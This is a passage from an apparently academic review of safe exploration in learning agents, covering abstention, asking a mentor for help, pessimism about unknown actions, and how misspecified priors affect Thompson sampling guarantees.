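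The radius of the trusted region does not depend on L either. If L is 1,000 instead of 1, the first commitment near the edge of the region could lose over 9,000 in a run of 10,000 rounds, in which a perfect agent earns at most 10,000. The theorem still holds, because the bound includes L and describes what happens as T grows. A designer who knew L was large could choose a smaller radius, which would make the agent abstain more often.

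Liaw and Plaut also assume that inputs arrive independently from a distribution that never changes. A hospital that opens a children's ward would break this assumption. Their model has no permanent traps either. A loss of 10,000 can wipe out everything earned in 10,000 rounds, but it is only 1% of what the agent could earn in a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error the agent makes in their model becomes tolerable if the run is long enough, which isn't true of a patient's death.

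In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut mentions the further restriction that the agent learns only where to use the policy it follows when it commits, and never improves that policy. The algorithm also ignores evidence from neighboring bins, although Lipschitz continuity makes that evidence relevant. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one bin could justify extending the trusted region around it.

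### Cheap and expensive uncertainty

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a more general principle for environments with traps: when an agent is uncertain what an action will do, it should be optimistic and try it if a bad result would do little harm, but pessimistic and avoid it if a bad result could be disastrous. Kosoy doesn't claim this is Bayes-optimal, but suggests that it may be a good enough approximation where computing the optimal policy is infeasible.

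To follow the principle, an agent needs a limit on the possible loss from an action before trying it. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the limit comes from L and the input's distance, and in a conservative bandit, it comes from the assumption that payoffs are bounded. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent has no such limit for either action, so following the principle would mean avoiding both, which is impossible. However, the agent doesn't need a full account of which actions are good. For example, a doctor may not know whether a new skin cream works but can be fairly sure that a small patch of it won't kill anyone.

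The agent also needs safe experiments that reveal something about dangerous ones. Kosoy has sketched a procedure in which each hypothesis in the prior comes with a list of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true. The agent experiments only with actions that appear on every remaining list. When the results rule out a hypothesis, the agent discards its list, which may make more actions available.

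Suppose a drug becomes dangerous above 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, and the agent doesn't know which. At first it may use only doses up to 10. If blood tests at that dose rule out the 10-milligram limit, it may go up to 20, and so on. But if patients' blood looks the same at 10 milligrams under all three hypotheses, the agent can never safely try a higher dose, however many patients it treats. The procedure also relies on the agent's hypotheses including the true one, with a correct list of which doses are safe under it.

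### The cost of caution

Pessimism can be impossible to correct. If an agent thinks that raising its left arm might lead to permanent disaster, it will never raise the arm and never learn that this is harmless. Almost any action could conceivably lead to catastrophe, so an agent that avoids every such action will do almost nothing. An agent that always abstains is useless, though it is perfectly safe in Liaw and Plaut's model.

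How much an agent loses depends on how well its training carries over to new inputs. Over 500,000 rounds with Cauchy inputs, if committing always gives a reward of 1, an agent that always abstains misses all 500,000. The cautious algorithm misses only about 24,000, from inputs outside its trusted region. If committing gives a reward of 1 − ‖x‖, always abstaining has a regret of about 140,000, while always committing has infinite expected regret. Always abstaining is therefore the better fixed policy if the designer can't rule out the second case, but an agent that can test its policy on familiar inputs doesn't have to choose between the two.

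In practice, agents can abstain selectively with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut reports an experiment in which twelve language models acted as agents on 144 tasks that involved using software tools. Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the agents that they could quit at any time raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. Telling them to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm, or lacked the information to act safely, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Plaut notes that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder to be careful, and that it used only one set of tasks.

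All of this assumes that abstaining is safe. A program that declines to send an email usually does no harm, but a self-driving car can't safely abstain in the middle of a motorway, and a patient with a heart attack may die if the agent does nothing. Where inaction can also be disastrous, an agent that doesn't already know what to do has to gamble or get the answer from someone else.

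## What can asking a mentor for help guarantee?

A mentor can settle the Heaven or Hell problem in one round by showing the agent which action to take. But an agent that asks about everything saves the mentor no work. Researchers therefore try to guarantee both that the agent does about as well as the mentor and that the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* starts with a problem in which only catastrophe matters. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's record. It either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff, p(t), is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through the whole run is then

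p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T).

Small risks compound over many rounds. With a risk of 0.1% per round, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, it must keep the risk to about 0.001% per round.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's, and the goal is for it to approach zero as runs get longer. This is much stricter than the usual goal of low average regret per round. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's risk per round averages 1/√T over a run of T rounds. The agent meets the usual standard because its average loss approaches zero as T grows. But in a run of 10,000 rounds, the risk is 1% per round, and the agent's chance of surviving is about e^(−100).

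People can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so the agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

A mentor's answer about one patient helps with the next only if similar cases call for similar actions. The paper assumes local generalization, which means that if the agent faces input x and takes the action the mentor would take on input y, its risk exceeds the mentor's by at most L‖x − y‖. For example, a doctor can probably treat a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray the same way as a 3 mm spot.

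Even with this assumption, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor for help falls to zero can have a regret that approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to fail where the mentor is certain to survive.

The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many short sections. There are two actions, and knowing which is right in one section gives no information about which is right in any other. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L divided by twice the number of sections.

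Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces a million rounds and 10,000 sections, but asks 1,000 questions. It has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, and guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were only 500 sections, the agent could ask about them all. If there were a million, each wrong action would do so little harm that the agent would probably survive.

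### Asking about unfamiliar cases

In this example, the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper's positive result requires the policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. There are two ways to meet this condition:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the hardest sequence of inputs can force on the best learner.
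- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which it contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. In this case, the inputs also must not be too concentrated on a few values.

For example, the class of policies that treat patients whose blood pressure is above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold treats the patient with the lower blood pressure and not the one with the higher. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always choose a patient whose blood pressure is in the range where the agent doesn't yet know whether to treat.

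The algorithm replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight. In each round, it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor whatever the input is. It lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently and picks one that fits the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy from the list, favouring those with high weights.
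3. It searches its record for the most similar input on which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If that input is more than a set distance away, or there is none, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to the record. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The Hedge rule's weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The distance check limits how much harm each mistake can do, because the mentor has taken the same action on a similar input. If L is 1 and the distance limit is 0.0001, a hundred mistakes add at most 1% to the total risk.

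The table shows how the paper's bounds depend on the number of input dimensions, leaving out logarithmic factors. The last column also sets all constants to 1.

| Dimensions | Regret (added risk of catastrophe) | Number of questions | Share of a million rounds spent asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^−0.33 | T^0.83 | 10% |
| 2 | T^−0.20 | T^0.90 | 25% |
| 5 | T^−0.09 | T^0.95 | 53% |
| 10 | T^−0.05 | T^0.98 | 72% |

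The agent must ask so many questions because it has to cover the space of inputs with answers. It would need to ask fewer if the inputs clustered together.

The designer doesn't have to know L. The agent's choices don't depend on the payoffs either, so the guarantee holds for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including kinds the designer never thought of.

### When actions change what comes next

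This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, even if the agent's own mistakes led to those inputs. Plaut and colleagues remove this limitation by letting both start from the same state and follow separate paths. Regret is then the difference between their total rewards, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of nearly T.

The proof turns a solution to an easy problem into a solution to a hard one in three steps, called reductions. The first takes any good algorithm that sees the right answer after every round and makes it ask the mentor in a random fraction of rounds instead. The second adds the distance check, which gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor when actions have lasting effects, with no further changes.

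The last step works because "catastrophe" can stand for any departure from where the mentor's action would have led. One departure can lose at most the reward of all the remaining rounds, so

regret ≤ (T + 1) × (bound on the total added risk).

If the added risk totals 2% over 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 200. As runs get longer, the added risk and the average loss per round both approach zero.

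With n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. This is T^0.75 for one dimension and T^0.95 for ten. Halving the bound on regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Building the list of policies takes a lot of computation, and the agent has to observe the complete state and know the class of policies that contains the mentor's. They suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded decisions, which could greatly reduce the number of questions. They would also like agents to learn from bad but survivable experiences, as a person becomes more careful after food poisoning.

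### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that only copies its mentor has no guarantee of doing better than the mentor. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets an agent learn the best policy from a mediocre mentor. It assumes that the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that, in every state, the mentor has some minimum probability of taking the best action.

Suppose the mentor takes the best action 5% of the time and safe but inferior ones otherwise. An agent that always delegated would do no better than the mentor. But because all the mentor's actions are safe, the agent can learn from them which actions it may take, then work out for itself which is best.

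The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. It uses Thompson sampling, acting on each hypothesis it draws for a number of rounds. Before each action, it checks that, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor would sometimes take that action. If not, it delegates to the mentor. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

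Kosoy proves that regret grows at most like the 3/4 power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − g), and that the number of delegations grows at most like the 1/4 power. At an effective horizon of 10,000, these powers are 1,000 and 10. But the constants grow at least like N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so with a hundred hypotheses both figures are at least 1,000 times larger. The bound on regret would then be uninformative until the effective horizon reached a trillion, even if all the other constants were 1. The proof also requires a finite number of states, so that the agent can meet the same state again.

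An earlier bandit model uses tests instead of a mentor. The agent can make any round a test, in which its choice of arm has no real effect but it still sees that arm's reward and catastrophe risk. In practice, a test might be a simulation or a review by a person. The model assumes that one arm is always safe and that the agent has estimates of how often it needs to test. These estimates may be too high in total by a constant factor, but never too low. Over T rounds, regret and the number of tests then grow at most like T^0.83, however bad a catastrophe would be.

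### Assuming the worst about new actions

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an unlimited number of world models, which can include every computable environment, and needs no measure of distance. In each round, it takes the most probable models until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. The Bayesian version of UCB also discards improbable hypotheses, but then plans for the best case.

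Suppose the agent has three world models with probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. A familiar action yields 0.6 under all of them. An untried action yields 0.9 under the first two but leads to zero reward forever under the third. Its expected reward is 0.86, so an agent that maximized expected reward would try it. So would the pessimistic agent with β = 95%, because the first two models have a combined probability of 96%. With β = 97%, the pessimistic agent also considers the third model and stays with the familiar action.

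To decide when to ask, the agent samples a world model and a mentor model from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, which means that every action might be ruinous.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5, the agent learns to favour the first.

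Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. It covers any event E that a computer can detect within limits set by the designer. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world. To define c, imagine a second world that is identical until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. The prior probability of this second world is c times that of the true one. Both worlds predict the same observations until E happens, so no evidence before then can make the second less credible relative to the first. While the second world is among the models that the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor.

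The designer doesn't have to describe E or even know it is possible. However, the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If c and w are both 1 in 1,000, limiting the probability to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for an initial period could make w much larger in practice. The agent is just as cautious about harmless new events, and the theorem doesn't protect against repeating an event that has already happened.

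The agent needs far too much computation to run except with very simple sets of models. Even the approximate version checks every possible future up to a certain length. With two actions, two observations, two rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, planning to within 0.01 means looking 44 rounds ahead, which gives about 5 × 10³⁹ futures. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

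*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a later, simpler version that uses an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent. The agent's prior includes rewards as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to high rewards therefore sees little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. If it expects an average of 0.9 and L is 999, a scheme that might raise the average to 1 isn't worth even a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting −999 forever.

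The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected average reward falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it falls noticeably short of the best mentor in no more than about T^0.67 of the first T rounds. They also prove that if a short enough program can detect an event, only a mentor can be the first to trigger it. The 2020 agent had no such proven limit on how often it fell short, and its safety bound also depended on how complex the environment was.

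These results still describe extremely long runs. With L = 999, the theorem's detailed bound on lost reward is uninformative until about 2 × 10²⁰ rounds. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but weakens this bound. Random handovers under the theorem's schedule also become less frequent only slowly. At a discount factor of 0.99, they leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million rounds and 26% after a billion.

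### When each question has a price

The methods above limit the number of questions but do not charge the agent for them. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study a bandit problem in which each question to a human gives a reward of −1. Each arm produces an outcome of 1 with an unknown probability φ and an outcome of 0 otherwise. A second unknown number, θ, measures how much the human prefers 1 to 0 for that arm. The expected reward is

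φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ),

which is high when the arm usually produces the outcome that the human prefers. The agent sees the outcomes but never the rewards. It can learn about θ only by asking, and each answer is a noisy yes or no.

Thompson sampling never chooses to ask, for the same reason that it never chose the cheap diagnostic tool in Francetich and Kreps's example. It only chooses actions that are best in some possible world, and asking never is, because it gives −1 while every arm gives at least 0. Without the mentor's answers, each arm's expected reward stays at 0.5, however much the agent learns about the outcomes. With 16 arms and uniform priors, the best arm gives about 0.80 on average, so the agent loses about 0.3 per round for as long as it runs, and UCB has the same fault.

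Simple schedules don't solve the problem either. An agent that keeps asking once every hundred rounds loses at least 0.01 per round. If it asks only in an initial phase, it may settle permanently on a worse arm. Jeon and Van Roy simulated this with 16 arms and found that even 500 trials of every action, including the questions, often failed to identify the best arm.

Information-directed sampling takes both the loss and the information into account. In each round, it sets the probabilities of its actions to minimize

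(expected regret)² / (information gained about the unknown quantities).

Suppose the most promising arm has an expected regret of 0.3 and yields 0.01 units of information, while a question has an expected regret of 1.8 and yields 0.2 units. The ratio of squared expected regret to information is 9 for the arm and 16.2 for the question. Asking with a probability of about 9% and otherwise playing the arm lowers the ratio to 7.0, so an agent that minimizes the ratio mixes the two. Later, the arm might have an expected regret of only 0.03 and yield 0.001 units of information, while a question yields 0.02. The ratio is then lowest when the agent doesn't ask.

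Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret over T rounds grows at most like T^0.75, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound is very loose. For 16 arms and a million rounds, it is about 9.5 million, although the agent can't lose more than 2 million. In their simulations, which averaged ten random problems, regret grew roughly like √T. But this problem contains no catastrophes. If one arm could be fatal, an agent that uses the same ratio has no protection against trying that arm to gain information.

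### How far an agent can rely on its mentor

Most of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so the safety they provide depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per round, an agent that matches it perfectly has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that if no nearly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use an agent.

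A single slip can do lasting damage in Kosoy's model. If the mentor takes an unsafe action once, the agent rules out every hypothesis under which the mentor would never do that, including the true one. It may then repeat the action on its own. (The next section deals with priors that exclude the truth from the start.)

The pessimistic agents' mentors have to avoid dangerous actions but don't have to recognize them in advance. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who watches an agent and steps in when necessary might miss a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if that person would never carry out such a sequence.

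All these models also assume the mentor responds within the same round. A surgeon on call may take ten minutes, and a driver who has been reading may need several seconds to understand the road ahead. Until help arrives, the agent has to abstain, which isn't always safe.

Even a low rate of questions can overwhelm a mentor who supervises many agents. If a thousand agents each make one decision a minute and ask for help with 1% of their decisions, the mentor gets ten questions a minute. Liaw and Plaut give the cost of a capable mentor as a reason to study agents that abstain instead of asking for help.

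The most doubtful assumption is that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs to measure the distance between states perfectly, which nobody knows how to do in general. Even small errors matter because the risk accumulates. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations, has a 1% chance of failing to recognize each one as unfamiliar, and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each time it fails. The risk is then 0.1% per situation, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 1,000 is again 37%.

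Experiments that Plaut describes show how hard it can be for an agent to recognize an unfamiliar situation. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents to collect a coin that was always next to the right-hand wall, so the agents could not tell whether the goal was the coin or the wall. When the coin was somewhere else, sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did worse than simply asking for help after a long time on the same level. That rule works for an agent that gets stuck, but it would not help one whose first wrong move is fatal.

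## What happens to the guarantees when the prior is wrong?

Many of the guarantees so far assume that the agent's prior describes the world correctly. The unknown option with two payoffs shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that a good discovery adds 1 per round, a bad result loses 11 once, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that believes p = 0.1 expects a trial to gain

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 11 = 0.1,

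so it makes one. If only one such option in a hundred is good, the expected result is really

0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 11 = −9.9.

The agent chose optimally given its beliefs. Experience can't correct its prior in time, because the agent has to decide before it has any data. Copies of the agent share the same wrong prior, so a thousand of them would lose about 9,900 in total.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the agent's prior or model and the world it acts in. In this example, the agent considers both possible worlds but gives them the wrong weights. An agent can also give the true world zero weight, which no data can change because Bayes' rule multiplies each world's weight by the probability of the data in that world. Or its model of the noise can be wrong, so that it misjudges how much evidence each result provides. For example, an agent that underestimates the variance of payoffs suffers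 rare large losses more often.

### Slightly wrong weights

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error in a prior by its total-variation distance from the right one. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. In the example, it is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. They prove that over T rounds, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns less than Thompson sampling with the right one by at most

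2 × T² × e × B,

where e is the distance between the priors and B is the largest possible gap between the mean payoffs of two arms.

The proof compares two agents in the same world, one with each prior, that share their random draws as far as possible. As long as they have seen the same data, their posteriors differ by at most 2e on average, so the chance that they make different choices in any one round is at most 2e. The chance that their choices have differed by the end of T rounds is therefore at most 2eT. If their choices do differ, the proof assumes the worst case, a loss of B in every round. Multiplying 2eT by T × B gives the bound.

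The table applies it to payoffs between 0 and 1 and a prior that is off by only 0.001.

| Rounds | Chance that the agents part ways, at most | Reward lost, at most | Most that any agent could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 100 |
| 500 | 100% | 500 | 500 |

The bound is uninformative once e reaches 1/(2T). For a run of 100 rounds, that is an error of half a percentage point, and few designers could claim to know a prior that precisely.

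Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. With a possible loss of 11 and 100 undiscounted rounds, believing p = 0.1 when it is 0.01 lowers Thompson sampling's average reward by about 3.4. The bound is 19,800 because it doesn't account for the agent's ability to abandon the option after one bad result. But Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the loss is about T²e/2 for some pairs of priors. Their construction requires far more arms than rounds, a setting in which ordinary regret bounds are uninformative too.

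More optimistic rules can be more sensitive to the prior. If an agent draws k worlds from its posterior and takes the arm with the highest payoff in any of them, both the bound and the worst case are k times as large as with a single draw. At the extreme, if an agent plays a particular arm whenever its prior gives that arm any chance of being best, a tiny change in the prior can completely change its behavior. The Bayesian version of UCB has a similar abrupt change in behavior at its plausibility threshold.

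One remedy is to estimate the prior from earlier tasks. A news site, for example, has only a few chances to recommend articles to each new reader, but it has seen many readers before. Halving the error e in the estimated prior takes about four times as many earlier tasks. Since e has to shrink in proportion to 1/T for the bound to remain useful, the number of earlier tasks has to grow in proportion to T². The people in those earlier tasks bear the losses from gathering the data.

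Simchowitz and colleagues tested the idea with 20 arms, 10 rounds and 16 possible worlds, four of which together had 90% of the probability. With a uniform prior, Thompson sampling spread its first choice over 16 arms, while with the correct prior it usually chose among four. With a learned prior, it soon did nearly as well as with the correct one. But Thompson sampling never used the arms that would have revealed which world it was in, just as it never chose the cheap diagnostic tool in Francetich and Kreps's example. The knowledge gradient used those arms, and with the correct prior it earned much more than any version of Thompson sampling.

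### A true world with little weight

*Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves a regret bound of 14√(KT) for Thompson sampling with any prior, but only on average over worlds drawn from that prior. The guarantee in *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026), for an agent that chooses among several learning algorithms, also requires a correct prior.

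If the prior gives the true world a probability p greater than zero, regret in that world is at most 1/p times the regret averaged over the prior. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the Bubeck and Liu bound on average regret is 1,980. The limit for the true world is then 3,960 if p = 0.5. If p = 0.1, it is 19,800, which is more than the agent could lose.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, work out the dependence on p more exactly for two arms and two possible worlds. In the worst case, regret grows like

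√(T/p) when p is small, and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

The first formula shows that cutting the true world's prior weight p from 1% to 0.01% makes worst-case regret ten times as large. When p is about 1/T, regret can grow in proportion to T. The second formula shows the value of a good prior.

In Liu and Li's example of a poor prior, a familiar arm succeeds half the time in both worlds, so the agent can't learn from it which world is true. The other arm succeeds slightly more than half the time in the true world and slightly less in the false one. For 10,000 rounds and a prior probability p = 1% for the true world, those rates are 53.5% and 46.5%. At first, the agent tries the better arm only once in a hundred rounds, and it typically needs about 460 trials of that arm before it considers the two worlds equally likely. Most of the run can pass before that happens. A wrong prior can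 therefore cause too little exploration as well as too much, and Liu and Li suggest that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general.

The proof uses a fact about Bayes' rule that also matters for safety. If p is the probability the agent gives to the true world, each result multiplies 1/p by the probability the agent gave that result, divided by the result's true probability. Suppose the agent expects a cure with probability 0.6 and the truth is 0.8. A cure multiplies 1/p by 0.75 and a failure multiplies it by 2, so the average factor is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. This makes 1/p a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Therefore p has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, however the agent chooses its actions. Evidence rarely rules out the truth by accident, provided the agent gave the truth some probability to begin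 with and models the noise correctly.

### Deliberately vague beliefs

A designer who doesn't trust a precise prior can use a vague one. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (Liu, Devraj and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that treat 0-or-1 payoffs as normally distributed, which makes Bayes' rule easy to compute but makes both the prior and the noise model wrong. It proves that if the agent's beliefs are vague enough, the regret of Thompson sampling with A arms over T rounds still grows no faster than about A√(T log T).

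A prior that is "vague enough" for the theorem can be very vague. If each arm's true success rate comes from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, one prior that satisfies the theorem is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, which puts more than half its probability on impossible success rates. The agent must also assume a noise variance of at least 3, although the variance of a 0-or-1 payoff is at most 1/4. The guarantee relies on these assumptions to make the agent optimistic, by keeping its estimate of the best available payoff at least as high as it should be.

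The method works because, when the agent's model uses normal distributions, its uncertainty about an arm depends only on the number of trials, not their results. That uncertainty therefore shrinks at the same rate even if the payoffs aren't normal. Over a million rounds with two such arms, the bound on regret is about 18,100, while choosing at random would lose about 128,600. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,570, which is worse than the 1,286 that random choice would lose.

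A vague prior adds to regret mainly at the start. For linear bandits with normal payoffs, *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) splits Thompson sampling's regret into an initial part, which increases with the spread of the prior, and a later part, which grows like √T and barely depends on the prior. The initial part is roughly the loss from one very bad action for each unknown quantity. This result assumes that the vague prior is correct, so payoffs really can vary as much as it implies.

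*Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports experiments with four families of priors in games whose state changes as the players act. Heavy-tailed and asymmetric priors made regret more variable early on but didn't change its long-run growth. This is reassuring if the agent will run for a long time and can recover from early losses.

### When no candidate model is true

An agent whose candidate models are all false may never learn the right action, however much data it collects. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what Thompson sampling does in the long run with two arms and two false models.

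Suppose payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. Model 1 predicts mean payoffs of 2 for arm A and 1 for arm B, so it recommends A. Model 2 predicts 1 for A and 2 for B, so it recommends B. After each trial, the evidence tends to favor the model whose prediction for that arm was closer to the arm's true mean. The table shows three possible worlds.

| True means of A and B | What the evidence favors | Long-run behavior | Average loss per round |
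|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.2 | Model 1, whichever arm the agent uses | Settles on A | 0 |
| 1.9 and 1.6 | Model 1 after trials of A, model 2 after trials of B | Settles on A in some runs and on B in others | 0 or 0.3 |
| 1.3 and 1.1 | Model 2 after trials of A, model 1 after trials of B | Never settles | 0.07 |

In the first case, which Dai and colleagues call uniform dominance, one model fits better on both arms, so the agent's posterior eventually concentrates entirely on it. Their regret table lists a loss of zero for this case, but that assumes the better-fitting model ranks the better arm higher. Suppose model 1 predicts mean rewards of 2.0 and 1.9 for the two arms, model 2 predicts 0 and 5, and the true means are 2.0 and 2.3. Model 1 is closer on both arms but ranks the worse one higher, so the agent loses 0.3 per round indefinitely.

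In the second case, called self-confirming, each model gains support from data on the arm it recommends. Early luck determines which model the agent comes to favor. If the agent settles on B, nearly all its later data come from B and keep supporting the model that recommends B.

In the third case, each model overestimates the arm it ranks best, so the agent loses confidence in whichever model it follows. On a logarithmic scale, each trial of A favors model 2 by 0.2 on average, and each trial of B favors model 1 by 0.4. These effects balance when the agent uses A twice as often as B. Its beliefs keep fluctuating even though the world never changes, so it explores forever and loses an average of a third of 0.2, or about 0.067, per round.

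For some levels of demand, a firm choosing between a high and a low price never stops switching if both of its models underestimate how strongly customers react to price. The high price sells less than either model predicts, which favors the model that recommends the low price. The low price then sells more than either predicts, which favors the model that recommends the high one. If the models instead overestimate customers' sensitivity to price, the firm eventually settles on one price, though it may be the wrong one.

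Switching to a different rule may not help. Dai and colleagues show that the models and the world determine which way the evidence shifts the posterior, so the same shifts occur under any rule that follows the posterior and gives both arms some chance. They expect that agents with more models will usually end up with one or a few, because it is harder for all of them to stay in balance. If every model recommends the same arm, Thompson sampling never tries another.

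An earlier paper with the same title, by Dai (2025), proves that the posterior quickly discards any model that another model beats by a clear margin for every action. The remaining models may still recommend the wrong action. The paper proves only that average regret stays below some constant, which is true of any agent if payoffs are bounded. In one simulation, the agent assumed a smooth curve relating its action to the reward, but the true curve had a dip at its peak. Its estimates never settled, but its average regret stayed fairly close to that of an agent with the right kind of model. In practice, the harm from a false model depends on how much worse its recommended actions are than the best ones.

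### Priors over neural networks

Larger learning agents often use neural networks, whose priors are hard to interpret. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward from each action. A Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can sample from this distribution for Thompson sampling. The designer must choose a prior for thousands of weights that have no individual meaning, and usually picks a normal distribution for convenience.

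Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found signs that this choice is wrong. They artificially sharpened the posterior, so that the agent acted as if it were more certain than its calculations implied. If the prior and noise model were right, this should have made the agent worse, but performance on four small video games improved as the posterior became sharper. Sharpening reduces exploration, so the agents may have been exploring too much. But it also changes the agent's predictions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

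Next, they examined the weights of trained networks from 18 other environments. Extreme values were more common than under a normal distribution, and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted much better. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior improved performance without any retuning. A prior fitted to the trained weights did better still and almost removed the advantage of sharpening in three of the four games, even though no data from these games had been used to fit it.

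The noise model was harder to improve. The agents' noise model was a normal distribution, but statistical tests rejected normality of the prediction errors in all 19 environments examined. When van der Vaart and colleagues used noise models fitted to the actual errors of well-trained agents, performance fell well below that of agents with only the improved prior, and in one game the agent learned nothing. They suspect that the fitted models' sharp peaks made the networks hard to train. Errors early in training also look different from those of a trained agent. A more accurate assumption can therefore make a practical agent perform worse if the rest of the method depends on the old one.

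### Guarantees for every world in a class

One way to avoid a wrong prior is to use an algorithm that doesn't need one, such as UCB1. Its regret bound holds for every set of payoff distributions between 0 and 1, because its confidence intervals are valid whatever the true means are. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the corresponding standard, minimax regret, which is the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst world in a class. For A arms and T rounds, minimax regret is at least of the order of √(AT).

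The drawback is that the agent can't benefit from knowing which worlds are likely. In Liu and Li's problem, a Thompson sampling agent that gives the true world a 99% probability has a worst-case regret that grows like √(0.01T), a tenth of √T. Bubeck and Liu show that if the agent also knows the mean payoff of the best arm and a minimum gap between that arm and the others, its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

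A guarantee for a class of worlds also assumes that the true world is in that class. UCB1's guarantee fails if a treatment can do more harm than the algorithm's payoff range allows, or if the treatment's cure rate changes over time, just as a Bayesian agent's guarantee fails if its prior gives the true world no weight.

### Judging a set of possibilities by its worst member

A designer who can't name a single probability may still be sure that p lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The agent can then judge a trial by its expected value at the worst p in that range. With a possible loss of 11, that value is −9.9, so the agent doesn't try the option. If p is really 0.1, the agent misses an expected gain of only 0.1. With a possible loss of 1, the expected value is slightly positive even at the worst p, so the agent tries the option.

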